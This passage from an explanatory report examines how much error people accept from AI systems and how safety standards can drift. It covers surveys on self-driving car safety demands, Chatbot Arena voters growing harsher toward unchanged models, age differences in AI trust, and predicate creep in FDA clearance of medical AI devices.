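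The researchers inferred the figure of four or five times as safe from how participants in these surveys rated different risks. Half of the participants read only about human drivers and half only about self-driving cars. They saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether each was easy or hard to accept. The researchers then worked out how low the risk had to be for a given share of each group to accept it, and compared the two groups. This design kept participants from simply taking the human figure and demanding something better.

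The results for deaths look quite different next to the real death rates that the researchers used:

| Road deaths a year per million people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
| Rate half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

For half of the South Koreans to accept the risk, self-driving cars would have to cut road deaths to about a thirty-eighth of the actual rate. In China the factor is 376. A car four or five times as safe as a real human driver would therefore still fall far short. The multiple of four or five compares the risk people say they would accept from machines with the risk they say they would accept from humans, and they don't accept the current risk from human drivers. Participants were somewhat less demanding about lesser harms. For crashes that only damage property, the multiple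 was 3.5 in both countries.

People may demand extra safety from self-driving cars partly because they doubt the safety figures. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and told them it was as safe as the average driver's. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable because they trusted its driving less, not because it frightened them more. Someone who doubts the figures might ask for a car five times as safe to get one that is at least a little safer. If those doubts fade as evidence comes in, the stated demand should fall too, which would be a justified revision rather than drift.

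Drivers also tend to overrate themselves. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, link extreme safety demands to this overconfidence and to a general aversion to algorithms. The psychologist Michael Nees found in 2019 that most American drivers he surveyed thought they were safer than average and wanted self-driving cars to be even safer than they were. A driver who believes she is half as likely to crash as the average driver will think a car that really is twice as safe as average is no safer than her own driving.

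### Living with driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury over more than 220 million miles than human drivers would have on the same roads, according to Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). By September the company's figure was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). A 94% reduction makes the cars about 17 times as safe by this measure, well above the four or five times in the surveys.

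Deaths are harder to judge. Defant (2026) notes in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* that American drivers were involved in 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, 220 million miles would bring between two and three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average driver, there would be about a 7% chance of no deaths over that distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through.

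Public opinion has not simply followed the safety record. *3 Questions* (Dizikes, 2017) reports that in 2017, 78% of Americans told the American Automobile Association (AAA) that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 19% trusted one. In later AAA polls, the share who were afraid fell to 63% by the end of that year, then rose to 73% the following spring, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It was 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. If people were steadily getting used to the technology, their fear would not rise and fall like this. Trust was also lower in 2025, at 13%, because more people had become unsure.

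YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in the survey. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. According to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, Britons most fear job losses, which a lower crash rate would not address.

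In San Francisco, where people encounter driverless taxis every day, support for them rose from under half of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in July 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group. Experience with the cars may have made people more accepting, but the cars on the streets had also changed. Cruise, a rival to Waymo, stopped operating there after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in October 2023. Residents in 2025 may have been judging a safer service by the same standard as before.

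Support for a service doesn't show how safe people require it to be. To test whether experience changes that requirement, researchers could ask Liu and colleagues' questions in a city before and after driverless taxis arrive, and in a similar city without them. Comparing riders with non-riders would not be enough, because people who trust the cars are more likely to ride in them.

Even an experienced company can anger people when its AI fails in a new way. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections to wait for instructions from remote staff. Nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, contrasts the coverage of the stopped cars with the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes with human drivers on an average day. His comparison is fair for deaths, but people also have reason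 to care whether stopped cars block fire engines.

### Why people demand more than they live with

South Koreans and Chinese people travel by road even though the risk is many times greater than most of them say they would accept. The easiest explanation is that people answering a survey can ask for ten times fewer deaths without having to pay for a safer car, drive more slowly or stay at home. Liu and colleagues also counted a risk as accepted only if people found it easy to accept, but many people put up with things they find hard to accept.

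Some people may also have picked whatever number sounded safe, because few have a feel for the difference between one death in 100,000 and one in a million.

When people have to choose between desirable features of AI, they can rank others above accuracy. Ploug et al. (2021) asked Danes to weigh up different features of AI in health care. Respondents cared most that a physician stays responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by whether the system is explainable and whether it has been tested for discrimination. All three ranked above performance. People who insist on near-perfect accuracy when asked only about accuracy might accept less of it if a doctor were responsible for the result.

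People already use medical AI more than their stated standards would suggest. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* cites surveys in which the share of British general practitioners using general-purpose AI tools rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, and 17% of Americans consulted such tools about health at least monthly. In Sweden, just over seven in ten physicians had tried chatbots, but few used them for clinical decisions. Those physicians may not have been ignoring their own standards, since people can reasonably accept more errors when a chatbot drafts a letter than when it decides who is having a heart attack.

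The Swedish public's stated demand could stay at 100% for decades while people came to rely on systems that miss one emergency in ten.

### Should AI have to be better than people?

One good reason to hold AI to a higher standard is that its mistakes can repeat. Suppose two radiologists each independently miss 10% of cancers. Both will miss the same cancer only 1% of the time, so a second reading catches most of what the first missed. A second reading by the same AI doesn't help if it gives the same answer each time. If all hospitals use that AI, they will miss the same kinds of cancer, much as Waymo's cars got stuck across San Francisco on the same night.

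But this is an argument about how to use AI. An AI that makes different mistakes from people can be valuable alongside a person even if it is no better than a person on its own. In the Stockholm trial, which covered 55,581 women, one radiologist and an AI found more cancers than two radiologists did and called back fewer women.

Uncertainty is another reason to require AI to beat humans by some margin. A system may do worse in a real clinic than in testing, and the margin makes it more likely to at least match humans there. The margin should shrink as evidence grows. But uncertainty can't justify demanding a car 376 times as safe as today's traffic.

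Some critics think driverless cars should be held to a higher standard than human drivers. A headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* calls human driving a "way-too-low" safety bar. The critics have a point, because a city deciding whether to allow a new fleet can set conditions it could never impose on millions of existing drivers. It may also be better to compare driverless cars with buses or lower speed limits than with the average driver.

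The main argument against requiring self-driving cars to be much safer than people is that more people would die during the wait. Road crashes killed an estimated 36,640 Americans in 2025. If self-driving cars were only 20% safer and replaced every human driver, they would save about 7,300 lives a year. A rule that kept them off the road until they were five times as safe would give up those lives in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 for allowing cars that are only slightly safer than people, largely for this reason. Liu and colleagues reply that the crashes such cars would still cause could turn the public against them, so fewer people would benefit. The jump in fear after the Uber death suggests this is a real danger, though the effect on opinion may not last.

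A strict standard makes more sense when the alternative is good. The Swedish respondents compared the AI with a nurse who catches 84 of 100 emergencies. An AI that catches 80 would be a poor replacement for her, but it could save lives where nobody answers the phone at night. Lenskjold and colleagues raise a similar possibility for hospitals short of radiologists. People who demand perfection when a nurse is available might accept much less if they would otherwise have to wait until morning.

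## Are later and younger users more tolerant of AI failure?

Most surveys of how much error people would accept from AI were conducted in a single year, so they can't show whether people who started using AI later, or were born later, tolerate more. The best evidence on later users comes from Chatbot Arena, where Chen and colleagues could see how people judged the same models at different times. The evidence on younger people comes mainly from surveys that compare age groups, few of which ask about errors.

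### The same models, judged for 15 months

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request and gets two answers side by side, from models the site picks. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or click "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chen and colleagues kept models that should not have changed: dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as the March 2023 GPT-4, and open models, which anyone can download as a fixed file. They dropped names that can point to a newer model from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on 2,231 different pairs of models.

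They then compared each pair only with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, a large increase given the average share of 17.1%. Estimating each month separately gives a slower rise of 17.8 points between May 2023 and August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a before-and-after comparison. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

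The models on the site improved a great deal during those months. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6% of all votes) as at the start (19.4%). If visitors had kept their May 2023 standard, the final share might have been only about 3%, a rough estimate from subtracting the 17.8 points from 20.6%.

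In 2024, when voters chose a winner between models of different strength, they picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time, with no trend up or down, while rejections kept rising. Voters who had become careless or clicked at random would have picked the stronger model less often. The stronger model's share did fall by as much as nine points in 2023, though there were few votes that year.

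### Harder questions, altered models and new buttons

People may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. The public log omits the text of the questions but records their language, whether they involved code or mathematics, and seven labels such as complexity, which an AI model assigned to every question using the same written criteria. Adjusting for all of these reduces the rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. For easy English requests with no follow-up questions, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

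Features of the questions that the labels miss could still affect the trend. Chen and colleagues calculate that these features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the trend away, but this assumes that even a full description of a question would account for very little of the variation in votes. If a full description could account for a tenth of the variation, the unrecorded features would have to matter only 2.7 times as much. The ideal test would use identical questions. The closest thing in the log is a set of frequently repeated prompts, for which the rise was similar (1.61) but too uncertain to rule out no change.

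A company can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, for instance by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of its answers. Such changes usually affect how much a model writes. Eight models kept writing answers of about the same length, and voters still became harsher on pairs of these models, by 1.16 points a month. Voters also became harsher on pairs of dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic (by 1.41 points a month) and on pairs of open models (by 2.12).

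The share of rejections rose by 1.03 points a month even between changes to the website's voting page. Programmers changed the page's code 56 times during the study, and a more prominent "both are bad" button would probably get more clicks. But the share jumped no more at the major changes than on ordinary dates that the researchers picked for comparison.

The jump on 7 August 2024, a week before the data end, is harder to dismiss. Daily traffic rose by 29% and rejections on unchanged pairs went up by almost nine points, perhaps because the mix of users had changed. Without that week, the overall rise is 1.56 points a month. The lowest of the 28 estimates that Chen and colleagues report is 0.97 points a month, which would still add nearly 12 points in a year, so the size of the change is in doubt but its direction is fairly secure.

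It is less clear why people became harsher. Meeting a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, which fits Helson's idea of a reference level built up over long experience. New top models had no consistent effect. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April 2024, but jumped by about five points when GPT-4o arrived that May. Because the models on the site improved at a nearly constant rate, anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes as well as model improvement does. ChatGPT was about half a year old in May 2023, so some of the early leniency may have been excitement about a new technology.

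### Newcomers and regulars

Chen and colleagues tested whether later users are harsher than earlier ones or everyone is getting harsher together. They followed 24,508 voters (strictly, network addresses) who were active for at least a month. The same voter became 1.90 points more likely to reject both answers with each month. In first recorded votes alone, each month's newcomers were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers than the previous month's.

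Because a first vote always falls on the arrival date, these numbers can't settle the question. At least three explanations fit both of them exactly (all figures are percentage points):

| Explanation | Change per calendar month, for everyone | Change per month of experience on the site | Change per later month of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cohort effect | +1.25 | +0.65 | 0 |
| No period effect | 0 | +1.90 | +1.25 |
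| No effect of experience | +1.90 | 0 | −0.65 |

For a voter who stays for a month, the calendar change and the change from experience add up to 1.90 in every row. For a newcomer who arrives a month later, the calendar change and the change from arriving later add up to 1.25. These votes are consistent with experience making no difference. In that case, later cohorts are more lenient than earlier ones, and their first votes are harsher only because everyone's votes became harsher.

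Among people voting on the same day, someone who joined a month ago is 0.65 points more likely to reject both answers than someone who joined today, in every row. This difference is rough because it comes from subtracting 1.25 from 1.90, and those figures come from different sets of voters. But another result points the same way. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections.

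Newcomers in 2024 were less tolerant than newcomers in 2023, but slightly more tolerant than the regulars voting alongside them. The simple updating rule predicts instead that newcomers will be less tolerant than regulars when a technology is improving. Perhaps regulars have learned where to look for flaws, or perhaps fussy people are more likely to keep coming back. Many newcomers to the site had probably used chatbots elsewhere, so they were not necessarily new to AI.

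The voters chose to spend their time comparing AI models, so they don't represent the general public well. The data are also more than two years old. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, so about a third of today's users may have started since the 2024 survey.

Voters were judging the quality of answers, not harm, and they could reject both without consequence, whereas someone who needs a letter finished by five o'clock may well accept a flawed one. Voters may also have read more closely without raising their standards.

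### Taking the drift out

Chen and colleagues looked separately at 18 unchanged models that had drawn many votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, rejections rose significantly. If the makers of those 17 models had watched only their own ratings, they could easily have concluded that something had gone wrong with their product, even though it had not changed.

The remedy is to measure how much the judges' verdicts on other models have changed and subtract that change. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 21% in May. Over the same months, the rejection rate for pairs of other, unchanged models rises by five percentage points. Five points of the model's six-point rise are then part of a general shift, and only the remaining point could be due to the model itself.

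When Chen and colleagues did this for all 18 models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction wasn't perfect, as three models still showed a significant rise and one now showed a significant fall. But the researchers calculated each model's correction without using its own votes, so this tested whether the drift was common to all of them.

It was a weaker test of what caused the drift, because the subtraction would also have removed any other change that affected every model, such as visitors all asking harder questions or a new page design drawing more clicks to "both are bad". Even unchanged models face new questions each month, so showing voters the same saved answers each time would be a stricter test.

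The same method could detect loosening standards, because people who came to accept worse answers would reject the reference pairs less often. A company whose ratings were improving could use it to check whether the improvement came from its model, provided it had saved the reference answers in advance. Chatbot Arena had unchanged models to compare only because it happened to keep showing old ones to visitors.

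### Younger and older people

Children born today will grow up with software that talks to them, which will probably affect what they expect of it. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) suggest something similar about how people understand AI. They expect younger people to adjust their ideas about what AI is more easily, because talking assistants have been around for much of their lives, whereas older people already had a settled idea of the difference between a person and a machine when they first met AI. This is a hypothesis for others to test, and it concerns whether people see a mind in AI, not how many mistakes they forgive.

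Surveys find large differences by age, but not all in the direction one might expect. The American figures below on chatbot use, confidence and expected harm come from Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported by Gottfried and colleagues. The multi-country figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The figures on inaccurate news come from another Pew survey, described by Media Confidential (2025), a media blog.

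| Survey answer | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots (US) | 66% (under 30) | 23% (65 and over) |
| Used generative AI in the past week (six countries) | 59% (18–24) | 20% (55 and over) |
| Very or extremely confident in using chatbots (US) | 31% (under 30) | 6% (65 and over) |
| Often or always click the links in AI search answers (six countries, people who had seen such answers) | nearly 40% (18–24) | 28% (55 and over) |
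| See news they think is inaccurate at least sometimes (US, people who get news from chatbots) | 59% (under 30) | 36% (65 and over) |
| Expect AI to be bad for society (US) | 48% (under 30) | 35% (65 and over) |
| Expect AI to be bad for them personally (US) | 37% (under 30) | 28% (65 and over) |

Young adults use AI far more than older ones do, but they also report more errors and expect more harm.

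However, the gap in expected harm is smaller than it seems, because far more of the older respondents said they weren't sure (21% for society and 29% for themselves, compared with 8% and 12% of adults under 30). Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected AI to be bad for society. For personal harm, the figures were nearly equal, at 42% and 39%. Similar shares of every age group, between 61% and 65%, also said AI was advancing too quickly.

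Trust varies less by age than use does. The Reuters Institute found that half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them, and young adults trusted them only slightly more than older adults did. The age gap in use seems to depend partly on the product. The gap was very large for ChatGPT, which people have to seek out, but there was no real gap for Microsoft Copilot or Meta AI, which are built into software that people of all ages already have.

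Age is also hard to separate from when people started using chatbots. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use in Pew's surveys rose from 55% to 66% among adults under 30, and from 12% to 23% among those 65 and over (Pew changed the question's wording slightly). So roughly half of the older users may have started in the past two years, compared with about a sixth of the younger ones. If older people notice fewer errors in chatbot news, the reason could be their age, their inexperience with chatbots, or that they use chatbots less often and see fewer answers.

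### A generation changing its mind

Young Americans' attitudes to AI can change quickly. In its yearly survey for *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup polled more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. About half used AI at least weekly, about the same as in 2025. But the share who said AI made them excited had fallen by 14 points to 22%, and the share who said it made them angry had risen by nine points to 31%. Even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points.

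This increase in anger can't be a difference between generations, because 14- to 29-year-olds in 2025 and in 2026 were nearly all born in the same years. It looks much more like a period effect. Someone comparing young and old people only in 2026 might have attributed the anger to growing up with AI, even though much of it had developed within the past year.

Young workers were also wary of AI's work. When Gallup asked which work they would trust more, 69% chose work a person had done without AI, 28% chose work a person had done with its help, and almost none chose work done by AI alone. The share who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. These workers seem to be getting more critical of AI, though they may be worried about losing their jobs to it as well as about its mistakes.

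The youngest people in the survey showed a slight hint of the opposite. Schoolchildren were more likely than the young adults to use AI every week (56% against 48%). They were also less worried about its possible effects on them. According to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), 74% thought that AI designed to complete tasks faster was likely to make learning harder in the future, compared with 83% of the young adults.

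The youngest use AI more and worry about it less, as we would expect if the baseline were shifting. But a large majority of them (74%) still worry, and teenagers may worry less than people in their twenties because of their stage of life rather than when they were born. The young adults had recently been through education and were looking for work or starting careers, and the schoolchildren may feel the same way in ten years' time.

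### Use, trust and tolerance

These surveys covered people's use of AI and their trust in it, but not how often it could be wrong before they would stop using it. Use and trust are easy to confuse with this kind of tolerance. But trust is partly a belief about how often the AI is right, so people can come to trust it more without accepting more errors.

A survey about trust can make the less tolerant of two people look more accepting of failure. Suppose Ana thinks a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and would accept 25%, while Ben thinks it gets 5% wrong and would accept only 2%. Ana uses the chatbot and Ben doesn't, even though he trusts it more.

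Young adults might be like Ana. They are more likely to say that chatbots give them inaccurate news, but also more likely to keep asking. In the Reuters Institute's latest survey of news audiences, reported by Press Gazette, 16% of people under 35 got news from chatbots every week, compared with 7% of older people. Only a fifth of all respondents said they trusted chatbots' answers. If young people know that the answers are often wrong and ask anyway, they are more tolerant in practice, whatever they say about AI's effect on society.

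Younger users might also be getting more out of the answers. In the 2025 survey, 48% of the 18- to 24-year-olds who used AI for news had asked it to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those 55 and over. A simpler explanation of an article can be useful even when it gets a detail wrong, and the reader can check the original. A wrong answer is less useful to an older person who asks for the latest headlines. Younger users could therefore accept more errors without having lower standards.

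Young people may also check more. They say they click the links in AI search answers more often, but people don't always click to check an answer. The Reuters Institute found that 46% of people who trusted AI answers clicked through often or always, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. People may mostly click because they want to read more, or those who click a lot may come to trust the answers because the sources support them.

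It is also unclear whether young users take bigger risks. In Pew's February survey, 27% of adults under 30 got medical advice from chatbots, compared with 11% of those 65 and over, but far fewer older people use chatbots. Among chatbot users, the shares work out to about 41% of the young and 48% of the old. Young users are more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support, however, with about 30% doing so compared with 9% of older users.

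One study asked about error rates and compared the answers by age. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, asked readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 imaginary services for reading eye scans. The services differed in whether a person or an AI read the scan first, whether anyone checked the result, how long it took, and the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%). The researchers used the rankings to work out how much each feature mattered to the 181 people who finished the task.

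Patients cared most about the error rate and about having a second reader, and hardly at all about whether the first reader was human. By the study's scores, they would prefer a service with a 20% error rate and an AI checking the results to one with a 5% error rate and no check. They may have assumed that the check would catch most of the errors. In Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, 43% of UK adults said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in the news if someone checked the facts.

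Age had no detectable link with the patients' preferences, but more educated patients minded a 20% error rate less. This is evidence, though not very strong, against a large effect of age on tolerance. Most of the patients had age-related macular degeneration, a disease of later life, so we can learn little from the study about young adults and nothing about people who grew up with AI. More than half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and some found the ranking too difficult. Clinton and colleagues also applied the error rate to the whole service, so the answers show how patients feel about errors in general, not specifically about errors by AI.

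### After seeing a mistake

In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and sometimes get them wrong, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In their later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Chatbot users can usually edit the responses they get, which may be one reason so many keep using them after mistakes.

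*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a recent experiment on how errors by generative AI affect people's reliance on it. The 577 participants, all American adults, saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written description. Each participant saw one, three or five failures. For some the tool failed on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complicated ones.

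Participants could then pay for a chance to use the tool, and would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Each person bid the most they would pay, and a computer picked a price at random. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure behavior, not just stated opinions.

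| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Average winnings if the tool kept failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People relied less on a tool that failed more, but only slightly. When it failed five times in ten attempts instead of once, the expected winnings fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only six. Ten attempts are a small sample, which could justify a drop of less than 20 cents, but someone who initially treated every success rate as equally likely should still have lowered their bid by about 17 cents.

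Participants may already have had firm opinions about AI that ten diagrams did little to change. They also had to write the tool's description themselves, so some probably doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. Low bids for the tool that rarely failed would be consistent with that doubt. People were still willing to pay for a tool they had seen fail half the time, which makes sense when a failure costs a few cents. The experiment provides little evidence about what they would do if a failure cost them their savings.

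The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that can't do simple things seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants who had seen easy failures lowered their ratings of how useful they expected AI to be more than those who had seen hard ones. Stated opinions of the tool changed more clearly than behavior, a gap similar to that among Americans who read AI summaries without much trust in them.

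An exploratory analysis suggested that failures on easy tasks may have mattered more to participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. If so, newcomers to AI might be less forgiving of such failures than people who already know that a system can write a good essay and still miscount the letters in a word. Tolerance would then grow with experience, whereas on Chatbot Arena the regulars were harsher than the newcomers. The researchers found the difference between participants only after looking through the data, so another experiment is needed to confirm it.

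In 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a few confident but wrong answers damaged people's trust in an AI system, and that this trust recovered very slowly. If the same happens outside the laboratory, someone who started with an error-prone chatbot in 2023 may still trust AI less than someone who started with a better one in 2026, even if both would tolerate the same number of errors.

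## How can official safety standards loosen without anyone deciding it?

Many official safety standards are relative, meaning they require a system to do at least as well as something else, such as an earlier product or a human worker. If whatever the system is compared with gets worse, the standard allows more failure even though its wording hasn't changed.

Officials can also build past failures into a new rule if they infer what is acceptable from what people have tolerated so far. People inside an organization can follow every procedure and still come to see a warning sign as normal.

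### Treating past tolerance as approval

Chauncey Starr estimated that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from ones they don't, using a method he published in 1969. For each activity, he estimated the chance of death per hour and the benefit, which he measured by what people spent on the activity or how much it added to their income. He assumed that society had found a roughly ideal balance between the two by trial and error, so he treated the risk people lived with as the risk they accepted.

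Starr concluded that accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. To set a limit for a new technology, an official could estimate its benefit and look up the matching risk. A formula like this magnifies small mistakes, so an official who overestimates the benefit by 26% will allow twice as many deaths. Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* re-examined Starr's numbers in 1975.

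The more basic objection is that people may put up with a risk without approving of it. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, classed Starr's method as "bootstrapping", meaning that it uses the past to guide future decisions. Drivers in the 1950s may not have known how dangerous their cars were, and they could hardly have bought one with airbags. Their choices reflected the options and information they had.

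Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that acceptable risk always depends on the alternatives, so no single number can express it for a whole society. They also thought that choosing a method is a political decision, because each method favors particular interests. Starr's method favors those who benefit from the status quo.

Google's AI Overviews show how this reasoning could loosen a standard. So many people read them that an official using Starr's method might conclude that the public accepts their error rate. When the links in the overviews became less reliable, people kept using the overviews. The official would have to conclude that the public accepts the less reliable links too, and the standard would loosen. If the links improved and the official applied the method again, the standard would tighten.

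### Comparing each device with the last one

In the United States, companies don't have to prove from scratch that a new medical device is safe and effective for most devices that need a review. Under a provision called 510(k), they can instead show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. According to FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

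The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device, which resembled one before that. Critics worry about "predicate creep", in which many small differences add up to a large one. *Left to Their Own Devices* gives the example of a test the FDA cleared in 2008 to help identify where a cancer started. The test compares a tumor's genetic activity with that of 15 common tumors. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and the predicate of that software was a system that screened people for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

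Accuracy could slip in the same way. Suppose a device makes errors in 10% of cases, and the regulator allows each new device to make up to 5% more errors than its predecessor. If each device uses the full allowance, the first successor errs in 10.5% of cases, the second in about 11%, and the tenth in 16.3%. A regulator who applied the same 5% margin to the original device would reject any successor with an error rate above 10.5%.

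The law doesn't allow a device to be 5% worse than its predicate, but tests can easily miss a difference that small. A study that tested the two devices on different patients would need about 58,000 cases for each device to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 10.5%. Testing both devices on the same patients would require fewer cases, but most companies still couldn't rule out a slight decline.

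Devices can also improve along a chain, and with AI they often will. If each device made 5% fewer errors than the last, the tenth would err in 6% of cases. But the legal standard wouldn't necessarily tighten, because each company proposes its own predicate, the earlier device its product is compared with. A company with a mediocre product could propose an older, weaker device that is still legally on the market.

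Some of the most notorious device failures involved long chains of predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, cites metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes as failures that researchers have partly blamed on predicate creep. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before the current law took effect in 1976. For six others, the FDA's database had no summary of the evidence, and the summaries for the remaining three contained no clinical data.

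### The chains behind medical AI

Most medical AI reaches the American market through 510(k), the FDA process for clearing a device as substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The FDA cleared 159 of them through 510(k). Those 159 relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 91 also used AI and 137 had themselves come through 510(k).

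The predicates had typically been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a steady 5% slippage per step would take ten steps, or about 22 years, to raise errors from 10% to 16.3%.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the chains further back for devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices descended from one that didn't use AI. The AI's task often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology. It is hard to see how a program that measures an organ could set a standard for one that looks for tumors. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI parts. That is reassuring, but a program that misses slightly more tumors than its predecessor might never prompt a recall.

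Neither study showed that AI devices became less accurate along a chain, and this would be hard to check from the public records. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity. Without both figures for a device and its predicate, an outsider can't tell whether the newer one makes more mistakes. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyzes coronary arteries, states that clearance is not evidence that patients benefit.

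Software updates could make the chain much faster. A company can retrain an AI system every month, so ten steps might take less than a year. The FDA now lets companies get a plan for future changes approved in advance, and 28 of the devices authorized in 2024 had such a plan.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, used simulations to study how a regulator could automatically approve or reject updates. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next did the reverse. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before. But after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower than at the start, and after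 ten they would be 6.25 points lower.

When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, accuracy consistently declined. In a simulation where the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better, comparing updates only with the original version led the regulator to approve ones that gave up earlier gains, because they were still acceptable by that comparison. The rules that best prevented decline required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

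Those stricter rules also slowed progress. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the final model under one of the rules was about 4% worse than under comparison with only the latest version. Feng and colleagues assumed that the patient population stayed the same over time, and they expect the problem to be more common where that population changes. Even the strict rules can't prevent bad approvals forever without holding back good ones, so the researchers suggest that human experts might do a full review every couple of years.

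### How regulators try to stop the slide

Drug regulators have faced this problem for longer. When it would be unethical to give patients a placebo, a company can test a new drug against an existing one and show that the new one isn't much less effective. If each new drug is then the one the next is tested against, doctors could end up prescribing a drug that works no better than a placebo. Researchers call this biocreep.

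GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, looked for biocreep among 18 drugs that the FDA had approved on this kind of evidence. Each trial set a limit on how much less effective the new drug could be, ranging from 5% to 20% and most often 10%. GAO found no sign of biocreep. The FDA had checked that each drug would beat a placebo, and officials said later trials would usually keep the original comparator unless the newer drug had proved better.

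This is good evidence that regulators can prevent the problem when they look for it. But 18 drugs are a small sample, two-thirds of them were for infections, and GAO checked how the trials were designed, not how well the drugs worked over several generations. Drug regulators can also use a placebo as a natural lower limit that doesn't get worse from one trial to the next, and AI regulators often have no equivalent.

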